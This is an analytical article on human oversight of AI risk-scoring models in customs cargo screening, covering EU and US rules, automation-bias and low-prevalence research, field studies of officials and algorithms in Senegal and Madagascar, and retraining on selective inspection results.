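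A human reviewer makes much less difference to a system's classification under the AI Act than to whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and the Commission states that a provider can't avoid it simply by adding a human. At most, the reviewer's role can help show that the system performs a narrow or preparatory task, which the Act exempts.

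The World Customs Organization report *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025), which does not necessarily reflect the organisation's official position, says customs systems "could" be high-risk. Under the Commission's later draft, an ordinary model that scores shipments for false values or unsafe goods is not high-risk, but a system that also assesses or detects people could be. The draft isn't binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

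Article 14 doesn't apply yet, even to the systems it covers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the start date for Annex III systems, including those for migration, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A grace period covers some systems already on the market, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

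### The American test

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding, or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, health, and public safety. The memo remains the reference point for later rules, such as OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which covers buying language models.

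An agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its effects, have someone outside the development team review that assessment, monitor the system and train its operators. It must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review for the people affected. The system needs a fail-safe where practicable. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memo creates no rights for the public, so importers can't enforce these requirements.

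M-25-21 applies to cargo more readily than the EU's list does. Its definition protects the rights of an "individual or entity", so companies count. It also presumes a use to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for enforcing sanctions, trade restrictions or other controls on shipping. A model that flags containers for sanctions breaches clearly falls under that presumption. A model that looks for undervalued shoes is harder to classify, because lost duty is not among the listed interests. The memo does not cover systems that follow only rules written by people.

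The memo's scope depends on the words "principal basis". OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but an agency can argue that a tool only supports an officer's decision. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes Customs and Border Protection (CBP), has relied heavily on this argument. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 83 uses of AI at CBP, 49 of them in law enforcement. Across the department, FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found 51 active uses that DHS classed as high-impact and 46 that it presumed high-impact but then determined were not. Many of the 46 were at CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In most cases, DHS's reason was that the tool only supported a decision.

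The public debate over the AI inventory has been about tools used on people, so it is unclear how CBP classes the models that score cargo. One of those tools, a mobile identity service for travellers, lost its high-impact status in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), CBP gave no justification and deleted the risk information it had entered. If CBP reasons about cargo the same way, it will probably class a targeting score as support wherever an officer opens the file. That reasoning doesn't work for the containers nobody opens, since a low score may be the main reason they go through. OMB's account of AI risks includes cases where an application "silently declines to take an action".

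### Arguments over keeping a person in every decision

One argument for having a person involved in every decision is dignity. Someone facing the power of the state should be able to deal with a human being who considers their case, not only with a calculation about people who resemble them. This is a good argument for travellers, and EU law already partly reflects it. In a 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, the Court of Justice required that a person individually review each automated match. The argument is much weaker for a limited company's container, although it may apply to a sole trader whose livelihood is inside.

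Context is a better argument for human review of cargo. A model works from the fields in a declaration and the records behind them. It may give an importer a high risk score because the supplier is new and the route unusual, while a broker could explain in one phone call that the old factory burned down. Only someone with the ability and time to ask questions will find this out. This supports human review of cases where there is something to ask about, but it is little reason for an officer to glance at every low-scoring parcel.

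The third argument is responsibility. An officer who made a decision can explain it, and a superior or a court can hold the officer to account. But an officer who approved 840 flags in a shift may not remember any of them, and the agency can then cite the officer's signature when something goes wrong. The EDPS cautions against adding a human to deflect accountability for the system. A manager who chose the threshold and knew the error rate could often better explain why a container was held.

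Supporters of system-level control start from the volume of scans. According to MeriTalk's *CBP Seeks AI/ML Tools to Speed Border Image Analysis*, CBP has asked industry for tools that would cut the average time officers need to examine images while increasing the number of vehicles scanned. If officers spread the same hours over more images, they have less time for each, and requiring a person in every decision may only produce more signatures.

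Consistency is another argument for system-level control. Two officers may treat the same container differently, depending on their experience or how near they are to the end of a shift. A model with a fixed threshold treats identical filings alike until managers change the threshold. But it also repeats its mistakes consistently. An officer who unfairly distrusts one supplier affects only the containers on that officer's shift, whereas a model with the same bias affects every container from that supplier at every port that uses it. Correcting the model fixes all those cases at once, so consistency is an advantage only if someone is looking for the error.

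Combining people and software doesn't always give an agency the strengths of both. The EDPS cites legal scholars who warn that people can slow the software down and their biases can make its results inconsistent, while the software works too fast for people to make informed decisions. The officer with 30 seconds per flag faces roughly that last problem.

### Whether oversight rules make bad tools acceptable

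Ben Green surveyed 41 oversight policies and found that they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. He argued that the evidence suggests people mostly can't, and that a rule requiring oversight therefore does harm. The rule reassures the public and lawmakers, so agencies can adopt flawed or controversial tools that they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When a tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the human reviewer.

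Green proposed putting the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the task at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. That justification would then need public review and approval through a democratic process.

DHS's record lends the critique some support. Just Security reported that, under earlier rules, the department treated certain tools as having no impact on rights because a human reviewed the output, even though the information might feed into an investigation or prosecution. Human review was therefore a reason to apply fewer safeguards. The EDPS shares part of Green's concern, arguing that treating people as a safety net for defective algorithms can lead organisations to put off proper testing.

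Human oversight is meant to work alongside other safeguards. The EDPS calls it one of several complementary measures, and Article 14 of the AI Act directs it particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met requirements on matters such as data quality and accuracy. Relying on those other safeguards is reasonable for high-risk systems, but the argument is much weaker for cargo models. Most of them fall outside the high-risk category, so neither Article 14 nor the other requirements apply to them. An agency that cites its officers as the safeguard may have no others in place.

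A defender of human review could also argue that Green's remedy is too general to help an individual importer. An officer reviewing a shipment can learn that a supplier's factory burned down last month, which no one could have known during a public approval process held two years ago. Green's proposal allows for this, because it would keep human review where an agency can show that it works.

Customs agencies have a more specific objection, that public scrutiny of a targeting model would teach smugglers how to evade it. That justifies keeping the variables and thresholds secret, but not how many seconds officers spend on each flag, how often they remove one, or how many searches find nothing. Those figures would let outsiders judge whether the oversight is real. Until agencies publish them, Green has the stronger argument about cargo.

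### Matching involvement to stage and severity

None of these arguments requires the same amount of human involvement at every step. A mistaken scan means a delay of some hours and a handling fee for the importer, while a mistaken seizure can mean losing the whole shipment and being prosecuted. There are also fewer cases at each successive step, so officers have more time for each one. A customs agency could divide the work as follows.

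| Stage | What a mistake costs | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Release after a low score | Dangerous or illegal goods enter, and the importer loses nothing | System-level control, with random controls and stop conditions |
| Selection for a document check or scan | Hours of delay and handling costs | A person on the loop who can cancel selections |
| Physical search | A day or more, and possible damage to the goods | An officer in the loop who has seen the image and the documents |
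| Long hold | Storage costs and lost sales | Meaningful review with written reasons, repeated at intervals |
| Refusal, seizure or penalty | Loss of the goods, and possibly a prosecution | An officer who decides on evidence about these particular goods |

If 20 of the port's 200 daily examinations turn into long holds, and each takes an officer half an hour to review, that is ten hours of work a day, which two officers can manage. Reviewing all 200 flags this way would take 15 officers, and most of their time would go to containers that a scan would soon clear anyway.

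Whether an officer reviews a case before or after the software acts should also depend on what customs suspects. If a detector suggests radioactive material, the software should stop the container at once and an officer should review the case straight afterwards, because waiting for approval could be the most dangerous option. OMB accepts in M-25-21 that human approval may not be practicable when an automated safety mechanism must act immediately. A suspected error in the declared value can wait, and customs may be able to check it after release by auditing the importer's records.

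Small burdens can also add up. If the software selects an importer's containers fifteen times in a year and officers find nothing, that importer has suffered more than many who face one long hold, yet no single selection would trigger a full review. The agency could count how often each importer's containers are selected and nothing is found and, after the third or fourth time, require an officer to find out why the importer's scores stay high.

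## Whether human reviewers correct the model

Suppose 100,000 containers pass through a port and 100 of them carry contraband. A model catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1,998 (2%) of the other 99,900. Its precision, the share of flagged containers that carry contraband, is 80 in 2,078, or about 3.9%. An officer then reviews each flag before customs examines the container. If the officer wrongly clears a tenth of the true flags, eight more loads of contraband get through, and the misses rise from 20 to 28. Reviewing flags cannot recover the first 20, because the model did not flag those containers.

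The review is still useful because it saves examinations. Suppose the same officer correctly clears nine in ten of the false flags. Customs then has 272 containers to examine instead of 2,078, and about one in four holds contraband. Managers could use the spare capacity to lower the model's threshold. If the model then catches 90 of the 100 containers with contraband and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, customs finds slightly more contraband with the officer's review than by examining every flag at the old threshold, and does far fewer examinations.

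| Arrangement | Contraband found | Contraband missed | Containers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs examines every flag | 80 | 20 | 2,078 |
| An officer reviews the flags first | 72 | 28 | 272 |
| Lower threshold, same officer | 81 | 19 | 581 |
| Lower threshold, officer who wrongly clears half of the true flags | 45 | 55 | 545 |

At the lower threshold there are 5,085 flags, and an officer who spends ten minutes on each would need about 850 hours. Whether that time is well spent depends mostly on how many true flags the officer wrongly clears. Review is worthwhile if the officer clears one in ten of them, but if the officer clears half, customs would find far more contraband by examining every flagged shipment.

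### Following the machine

Automation bias can lead an officer to confirm a flag even though the packing list explains the odd-looking load, and the importer then pays for a pointless search. It can also lead an officer to pass a suspicious-looking container because the software didn't flag it.

Whether reviewers correct a system depends partly on where they look. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, cite eye-tracking research in which people mainly inspected the areas that a system had marked. They tested what happens when the mark is in the wrong place. They recruited 112 cabin-baggage screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. Each screener had 15 seconds to judge each of 534 X-ray images of bags, 24% of which contained a bomb, a gun or a knife. A simulated explosives detector drew red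 frames around suspicious areas and caught 75% of the bombs. Its false alarms all fell on harmless bags for one group of screeners, on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image for a second group, and on a mixture of the two for a third.

Misplaced frames lowered the share of knives that screeners found by about 8 percentage points. The effect was weaker for guns, which are easier to spot. A misplaced DIRVA box could likewise draw a Lithuanian analyst's attention away from hidden cigarettes. Huegli and colleagues expect a larger effect in real work, where weapons are much rarer than in their test.

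The experiment also produced good evidence in favour of human reviewers. Screeners acted on correct alarms far more often than on wrong ones. The detector missed a quarter of the bombs, but screeners working with it found between 90% and 93% of all bombs, including most of those it had missed. They could catch these because they looked at every image, with or without a frame. A Lithuanian analyst who receives the scans of a whole train is in a similar position, if there is time to look, but a targeting officer who opens only flagged files never sees the ones the model failed to flag.

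Automation bias doesn't appear in every study. In two linked experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers attributed the prediction to an algorithm for some participants and to a human expert for others, and found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. In the second experiment, however, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. A customs officer with a low opinion of goods from one country might likewise readily confirm flags on those goods and question the rest. Managers could look for this by comparing how often each officer lifts flags for each country of origin.

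### Ignoring the machine

Officers can also err by disregarding a model that is right. People may stop responding to alarms after too many false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), 122 airport screeners did a simulated X-ray task with explosives detectors of varying reliability. A detector that was good at telling bags with explosives from bags without them helped most where screeners did badly on their own, and added little where they already did well.

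The screeners' response to alarms depended on the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. When precision was 30% and the detector raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags, the screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. Hügli and colleagues advise giving operators clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when precision is below 50%.

The cargo model in the example has a precision of 3.9%, far below that line, because there are 999 clean containers for each one with contraband. It wrongly flags only 2% of clean containers, while the detectors now in use at airports raise false alarms on 6% to 20% of bags, according to Huegli and colleagues. To reach 50% precision while still catching 80 loads, the model could wrongly flag no more than 80 of the 99,900 clean containers, a rate of 0.08%. A model that looks for something common, such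 as undervalued goods, will have much higher precision with the same error rates.

An officer who works with the example model for a few months will learn that its flags are nearly always wrong and that the containers it doesn't flag are nearly always clean (97,902 of 97,922). Both lessons are accurate, but they make the officer more likely to let contraband through, by dismissing correct flags too easily and by trusting the absence of a flag.

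### Missing what is rare

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear, even without software to mislead them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for a tool in images made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one. When only 1% of the images did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

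Training doesn't remove the tendency to miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and US airport security agents among the people susceptible to it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is unlikely to be the only cause.

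Contraband in cargo can be much rarer than 1%. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the nearest comparison, a game in which players searched images of bags for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the example, 20 of the 97,922 unflagged containers carry contraband, or about 0.02%. If customs scanned all of them and officers did as well as the players did with the rarest items, they would find about five of the 20. At 30 seconds per image, this would take more than 800 hours. Officers are better trained than players, but cargo images are harder to read than images of bags.

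Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the remedy depends on the cause. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a shift in response tendency, in which screeners become more willing to answer that nothing is there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in some circumstances the misses are partly motor errors. After a long run of "nothing there" answers, people give that answer too quickly and regret it. A button that reopens the previous case would help with such slips. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention, after testing 60 members of the public with targets in either 10% or 50% of the images.

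If wandering attention is the main cause, breaks matter more than instructions. European aviation rules require screeners to stop for at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. A Lithuanian analyst may spend 30 minutes on a full train, which is already longer than that limit.

### When the model is better than the officer

An agency that could let its model act alone needs to compare the model by itself with an officer and the model working together. Much of the research instead compares people who have a machine's help with people who don't.

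*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from over 100 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g (the gap between two groups' average performance, in standard deviations) of 0.64. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07.

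The average combines two opposite results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the same data, reports that combining the person and the AI gained 0.46 where the person was better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. In the second case, people presumably overrode correct advice more often than they corrected bad advice. An officer reviewing a strong model's flags might do the same and still feel helped, because the officer's own results would improve.

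The loss does not seem limited to early systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the same meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, but a newer synthesis by the researchers who ran that meta-analysis found a loss again. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier collection. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

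The 2026 synthesis covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images. It leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which are closer to a customs risk score. The 2024 collection consists mostly of older kinds of AI, so it is the better guide to cargo screening, although its experiments are less recent. Results also vary so much between experiments that an average can't predict what would happen at a particular port. And the synthesis depends on AI agents reading papers correctly, since the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Still, the agreement between two almost separate bodies of research is hard to dismiss, and an agency shouldn't assume that adding a reviewer makes a good model better.

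Human reviewers could plausibly help with unusual cases, such as a smuggling method absent from the model's training data, but there is little laboratory evidence that they do. In an experiment described in *Confirmation bias*, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, even though the examples were unlike those the AI had learned from.

More encouragingly, combinations in the 2026 synthesis did better where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. The researchers call this finding exploratory, because experiments with a division of labour may differ from the rest in other ways. Examples of such a division include DIRVA reading wagon numbers and an officer phoning a broker. An officer who only rereads the fields the model has already scored probably adds little.

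### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

Officials sometimes select cases better than an algorithm does. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in Senegal, where tax inspectors chose half of the tax administration's annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm with transparent rules chose the other half. The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They didn't reduce corruption either. A machine-learning model would have raised the amount of detected evasion only moderately. Bachas and colleagues attribute the inspectors' better results to their expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

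The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Bachas and colleagues report 89% less evasion in the version that the Centre for Economic Policy Research published, but 47% less in the World Bank's working paper. The bank's analytics team has since rerun the computations, according to *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026).

The comparison may also be unfair to the algorithm. Inspectors chose half of the cases but were responsible for auditing all of them, and they left more of the algorithm's cases undone. If they also put less effort into the algorithm's cases that they did audit, its choices would look worse than they were. This concern applies to customs too, because the value of flagging a container depends on how well it is then searched.

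Other research in Senegal points the opposite way. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compares officials' discretion in taxation with an algorithm, and attributes the gaps in performance to officials' limited knowledge rather than to collusion with taxpayers. Taxpayers who owed the same amount didn't mind whether an algorithm had made the decision. The two results are compatible, because an inspector who has audited firms for years may know things that no database contains, while an official with little information may do worse than a formula. A customs targeting officer could be in either position, depending on whether the shipment comes from a familiar importer or from one of millions of anonymous online sellers.

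### Madagascar, where discretion was for sale

So far, this section has treated an officer's wrongly clearing a true flag as an honest mistake. In the port of Toamasina, which collects more than three-quarters of Madagascar's non-oil tax revenue, about 16 inspectors a year handled the import declarations, and the rules required the computer system to assign declarations to them at random. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it did by searching records from 2015 to 2018 for inspectors who were paired with particular customs brokers far more often than random assignment would produce.

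Chalendard and colleagues found that 10% of declarations had gone to inspectors in breach of the random assignment rule. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud in them less often. Had they been assigned at random, the average tax on each would have been 26% higher and the port's total revenue 3% higher. Chalendard and colleagues did not observe bribes, but they infer that brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted, and no other explanation fits the whole pattern well.

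Customs responded by handing the random assignment to an outside organisation, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. Within a few months, IT staff had bypassed the outside system by withholding 7.2% of declarations from it, and the old pairs of inspectors and brokers reappeared among the withheld declarations.

The two most corrupt inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses in any given half-year. The most corrupt inspectors also collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because they had arranged to receive the most valuable cases. An agency that ranked its reviewers by revenue would have ranked them highly. If corruption explains some of the eight true flags that the officer in the example wrongly clears, those eight are also likely to be the most valuable loads.

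*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) reports a 14-week trial with Madagascar's customs in 2018 and 2019 that tested whether better information improves inspectors' work. The researchers randomly chose some high-risk declarations to receive detailed comments from the risk unit, and marked others as subject to later monitoring. When inspectors had no outside valuation of the goods, the comments raised the rate of reported fraud by 3.1 percentage points and tax yield by one point. Only comments with specific figures, such as prices or references to earlier transactions, made a significant difference.

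The monitoring mark led inspectors to scan more shipments, but they found no more fraud and collected no more revenue. Strikes and an election around that time may have weakened the threat of sanctions. Long experience may have weakened it too, since only 6% of inspectors believed that the service punished unethical behaviour. Even good information had less effect on revenue where the sums at stake were large and a bribe was worth more. Chalendard and colleagues caution that a detailed comment may work partly by making it easier to catch an inspector who ignores it.

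### What carries over to cargo

The laboratory studies can show that a mechanism exists, such as a frame drawing a screener's attention, and how strongly it acts under known conditions, because the experimenters know which bags contain a knife. They are a poor guide to how often officers in a port correct the model. A baggage screener decides within 15 seconds from one image, while a cargo officer may have a declaration, an importer's history and a telephone. Screeners in an experiment also don't have to explain to a superior why they removed a flag.

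The tax and customs studies, by contrast, involve real officials, money and temptations, but evasion comes to light only where someone looks for it. An audit of a firm is also a long investigation, more like a customs check of an importer's books after the goods are released than the review of a flagged shipment. Madagascar's inspectors worked in a service where corruption was widespread, so the losses there are a poor guide to the size of losses in Lithuania. Any agency that lets officers lift flags should still consider the same weak points.

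An agency can measure how often its own reviewers miss contraband, but ordinary casework provides few cases that test this. Suppose officers recorded a decision on each of the 2,078 flags in the example and customs then examined every container regardless. Only the 80 containers that held contraband would show whether officers recognise it. If officers had wrongly cleared eight of them, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 19%. A trial of 200 flags would include only about eight containers with contraband, too few for a useful estimate.

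### Evidence before the score

One way to limit automation bias is to delay the model's advice. The officer would first see the image, the declaration and the importer's record, and note a provisional judgment. The screen would show the score and any box only after that, and the officer would then make a final choice. Indian customs officers, by contrast, study the X-ray image while the models' results arrive.

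If officers recorded their own judgment of a scan before seeing the model's output, a box the model had drawn in the wrong place could not steer their first look. The agency would also have separate records of the officer's judgment, the model's score and the final decision, and could compare them to find out which is best and whether human review improves the results.

Having officers record their own judgment before they see the model's assessment has drawbacks. Each case takes longer, and officers who have committed to a view may cling to it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that people discount AI even when it is right. Withholding the assessment also achieves little if officers see only flagged files, because they already know the model flagged each one. The queue would need to include some unflagged containers, which random controls could supply.

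If the model proves more accurate than officers, the agency could limit their power to dismiss its flags. After their experiment on misplaced frames, Huegli and colleagues recommended a second search of every bag with an explosives alarm, while screeners continue to inspect all the images. Under this rule, screeners can add suspicions but can't dismiss the machine's alarms. Opening a container takes much more work than searching a bag again, so for cargo the rule makes sense for scans and document checks. An officer could still cancel a scan by citing a specific fact that the model lacked, and would have full discretion over whether to order a physical search.

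### Planted cases

Airports already test their screeners with threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded pictures of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. The inserted pictures give screeners more frequent feedback than rare real threats can, and they let managers measure performance. Together with covert tests, they raise the share of images containing a threat to about 2–4%.

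A customs service could do the same with cigarettes or drugs. Lithuania scans about 490 vehicles and wagons a day, so planting ten images a day would bring the share to about 2%. To test whether analysts correct the model, and not only whether they read images well, the agency should give some planted cases a low score and no box, and others a box in the wrong place. A hundred planted cases would give the agency more true cases than ten days of flags at the port in the example. The agency could also plant declarations with false values to test officers who never see an image.

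Planted test cases may be more useful for measuring searchers' performance than for improving it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also produced more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what a second screener achieves. Having two people read each image doubles the staff cost, so a port could probably afford it only for containers that the model or an earlier officer flagged.

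### Reasons for overrides

A written reason lets others check an override. If an officer lifts a flag because the supplier's old factory burned down, a colleague can confirm it, and the data team can stop the model from flagging later shipments for the same reason. They can do neither if the officer writes only "looks fine". In the Madagascar trial, only comments with concrete figures changed what inspectors found, which supports asking officers for specifics.

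Requiring reasons only from officers who disagree with the software would add to the pressure to agree. The new Customs Code has the same imbalance, since national customs authorities have to give reasons only when they depart from the EU Customs Authority's recommendations. An agency could even out the burden by also requiring reasons for a random sample of confirmed flags. The reasons should be short enough to leave officers time to examine the file.

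Somebody also has to read the reasons and act on them, or they will become another monitoring mark that changes little besides the paperwork. Re-examining lifted flags at random would be a slow way to catch bad decisions. The officer in the example lifts about 1,806 flags, of which eight are true, so checking one in ten would take about 180 examinations and most likely find one load of contraband or none. The method from Toamasina takes less work. The system assigns flags to officers at random, an outside body keeps its own copy of the assignments and overrides, and an auditor looks for officers who lift one broker's flags, or receive one broker's cases, more often than chance would explain. The auditor should also check that every flag reached the outside body, because in Toamasina the declarations that never arrived there were the ones that IT staff had diverted.

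## How to oversee a model that learns from its own inspections

An officer's mistake can affect later shipments because agencies train new versions of a model on the results of past examinations. If an officer wrongly clears a flagged container, it leaves unopened, customs never learns that it held contraband, and the data team has one fewer example of what the model should catch. Far more examples are missing because nobody opens most of the containers that get a low score.

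### How the loop works

Customs knows the outcome only for the shipments it examined, a gap in the data that statisticians call selective labels. When a model helps choose which shipments to examine and then learns from the results, the gap grows with each round.

1. The model scores the arriving shipments, and customs examines those with the highest scores.
2. Officers record what they find in each one.
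3. The data team adds these results to the training data and retrains the model.
4. The new version scores the next arrivals, and customs again examines the highest scores.

A shipment with a low score is not inspected, so the model learns nothing from it. This is the case for most shipments. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) reports that most customs offices examine only around 1–5% of imports. *GraphFC* (2023), which describes a fraud model built for this shortage of inspection results, says inspection rates above 90% are rare.

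A data team makes the gap worse if it counts unexamined shipments as clean. Suppose 10,000 containers arrive from each of two countries, and 2% from each are in breach. Customs examines 500 from the first country and finds about ten breaches, then examines 100 from the second and finds about two. If the training data lists every other container as clean, the first country appears five times as risky as the second, only because officers examined five times as many of its containers.

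Agencies can update the model periodically or continuously. With periodic retraining, the data team collects inspection results for some weeks or months, trains a candidate version and installs it on a set date. The version in use doesn't change between those dates. With continuous updating, the software adjusts the model after each result or small batch, so two identical declarations filed on the same afternoon could receive different scores. DIRVA and the Korean system can both learn from inspection results and could work either way. The important issue for oversight is whether a changed model starts scoring shipments before anyone has approved it.

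Periodic retraining doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, but it lets people test a fixed version of the model and reject the next one if necessary. An agency that retrains every night and installs the result unchecked is effectively updating the model continuously.

### A lane that drops out of the data

Suppose 2% of the containers on one trade lane, say furniture from a particular port, are undervalued, and customs has examined 100 containers from that lane. Each container has a 98% chance of being correctly valued, so the chance that officers found nothing in all 100 is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Across 50 such lanes, officers would on average find nothing in six or seven by luck.

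A model trained on these records may stop selecting containers from lanes with no recorded fraud. Customs then examines nothing on those lanes, so their record stays at zero in 100 however much fraud passes through. If 2% of the containers on a lane are undervalued and it carries 10,000 a year, about 200 undervalued containers a year never appear in the data.

The opposite error, in which chance makes a lane look riskier than it is, tends to correct itself. A lane with the same 2% rate has about a 5% chance of producing five or more finds in 100 examinations, which would suggest at least two and a half times its true risk. Customs then examines it more often, finds less than expected, and the score comes down, though honest importers pay for the extra searches in the meantime. If a model follows only its own scores, the errors that persist will therefore tend to be lanes it wrongly treats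 as safe.

Finding nothing in 100 examinations is weak evidence that a lane is clean, because a true fraud rate of almost 3% could produce the same result. One remedy that needs no extra examinations is to blend each lane's record with the average for similar lanes. If that average is 2% and the data team gives it the weight of 100 examinations, a record of zero in 100 becomes an estimate of 1%. Lane, Arthur and colleagues (2017), in *When does poor governance presage biosecurity risk?*, used this kind of smoothing on five years of Australian fruit and nut inspections, and it predicted the next year's pest finds better than the raw rates did. But when there are only 200 examinations a day to assign, a lane at 1% still ranks below a lane at 5%, so smoothing keeps its score above zero without getting its containers opened.

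Customs needs about 149 random controls to have a 95% chance of finding at least one undervalued container on the lane, assuming officers recognise every undervalued load they open. If they recognise only 70%, it needs 213.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies the same problem in insurance, where investigators check the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. It proves that an insurer can update its model with the usual formula, as if it had picked the claims at random, provided the choice depended only on data already in the model. But the formula can't make up for kinds of claim that nobody investigates. In the paper's simulations, always choosing the highest scores could leave the model with wrong estimates however many results came in. Drawing claims at random, with a higher chance for higher scores, appeared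 to lead to the right estimates, though the paper doesn't prove this in general.

Customs often doesn't meet the condition in that proof, because officers also act on information that the model doesn't have, such as the criminal intelligence behind most of the cigarette smuggling cases that Lithuania detects. If an informant leads officers to a container of floor tiles and the data team adds the case to the training data without noting the tip-off, the model may learn that floor tiles are risky. If customs records why it chose each shipment (a score, a tip-off or chance), the data team can treat these cases separately.

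### What exploration costs and gains

Researchers call it exploitation when customs examines the shipments a model rates as most suspicious, and exploration when it examines others to learn from them. Kim and colleagues tested how to balance the two on import records from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. Customs there had examined nearly everything, so the researchers knew what inspectors had found even in goods that their model would have let through.

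One study simulated several years of customs work. Its model started with one month of inspection results and was retrained every week while the share of goods examined fell from 100% to 10%. One version examined only the items with the highest scores, and another chose a tenth of its examinations at random. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) added a fourth country, C, used a simpler model, and varied the share of random examinations from zero to 100% in steps of ten points.

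| Country | Share of imports in breach | Revenue caught without exploration (Kim and colleagues) | Revenue caught with 10% random (Kim and colleagues) | Best exploration share (Mai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% | 0% |
| N | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% | 0% |
| T | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 10% |
| C | 1.7% | not tested | not tested | 20% |

The revenue figures are shares of the most that customs could have collected with the same number of examinations. In country T, the model without exploration did little better than choosing every item at random, which collected 11.1% of that maximum. Trade there had changed quickly. For one group of goods, two countries supplied most imports in 2015, and a third had replaced them by 2017. Kim and colleagues estimate that the randomly chosen items could account for only about 1% of revenue directly, so nearly all of the gain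 came from what the model learned from them. Three methods that picked informative items in more elaborate ways did only about one percentage point better than chance in country T.

Exploration loses some revenue where trade is stable. Mai and colleagues built a system, ADAPT, that adjusts its exploration share each week. Over the whole period in country M, it caught 56.2% of the achievable revenue, against 61.9% for a model that never explored. In country N the figures were 71.0% and 74.0%. In country T, ADAPT caught 43.9% and the model without exploration 14.1%. An agency that explores unnecessarily loses a few points of revenue, but one that fails to explore when it needs to can lose most of it. An agency can't tell which case it is in unless it examines some goods that the model would have passed.

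The difference is clearest for new importers, because the model has no history for them. In country T, the model without exploration caught 1.1% of the achievable revenue on their goods and ADAPT caught 13.2%. In country C, after 2018, the figures were 34.6% and 39.5%.

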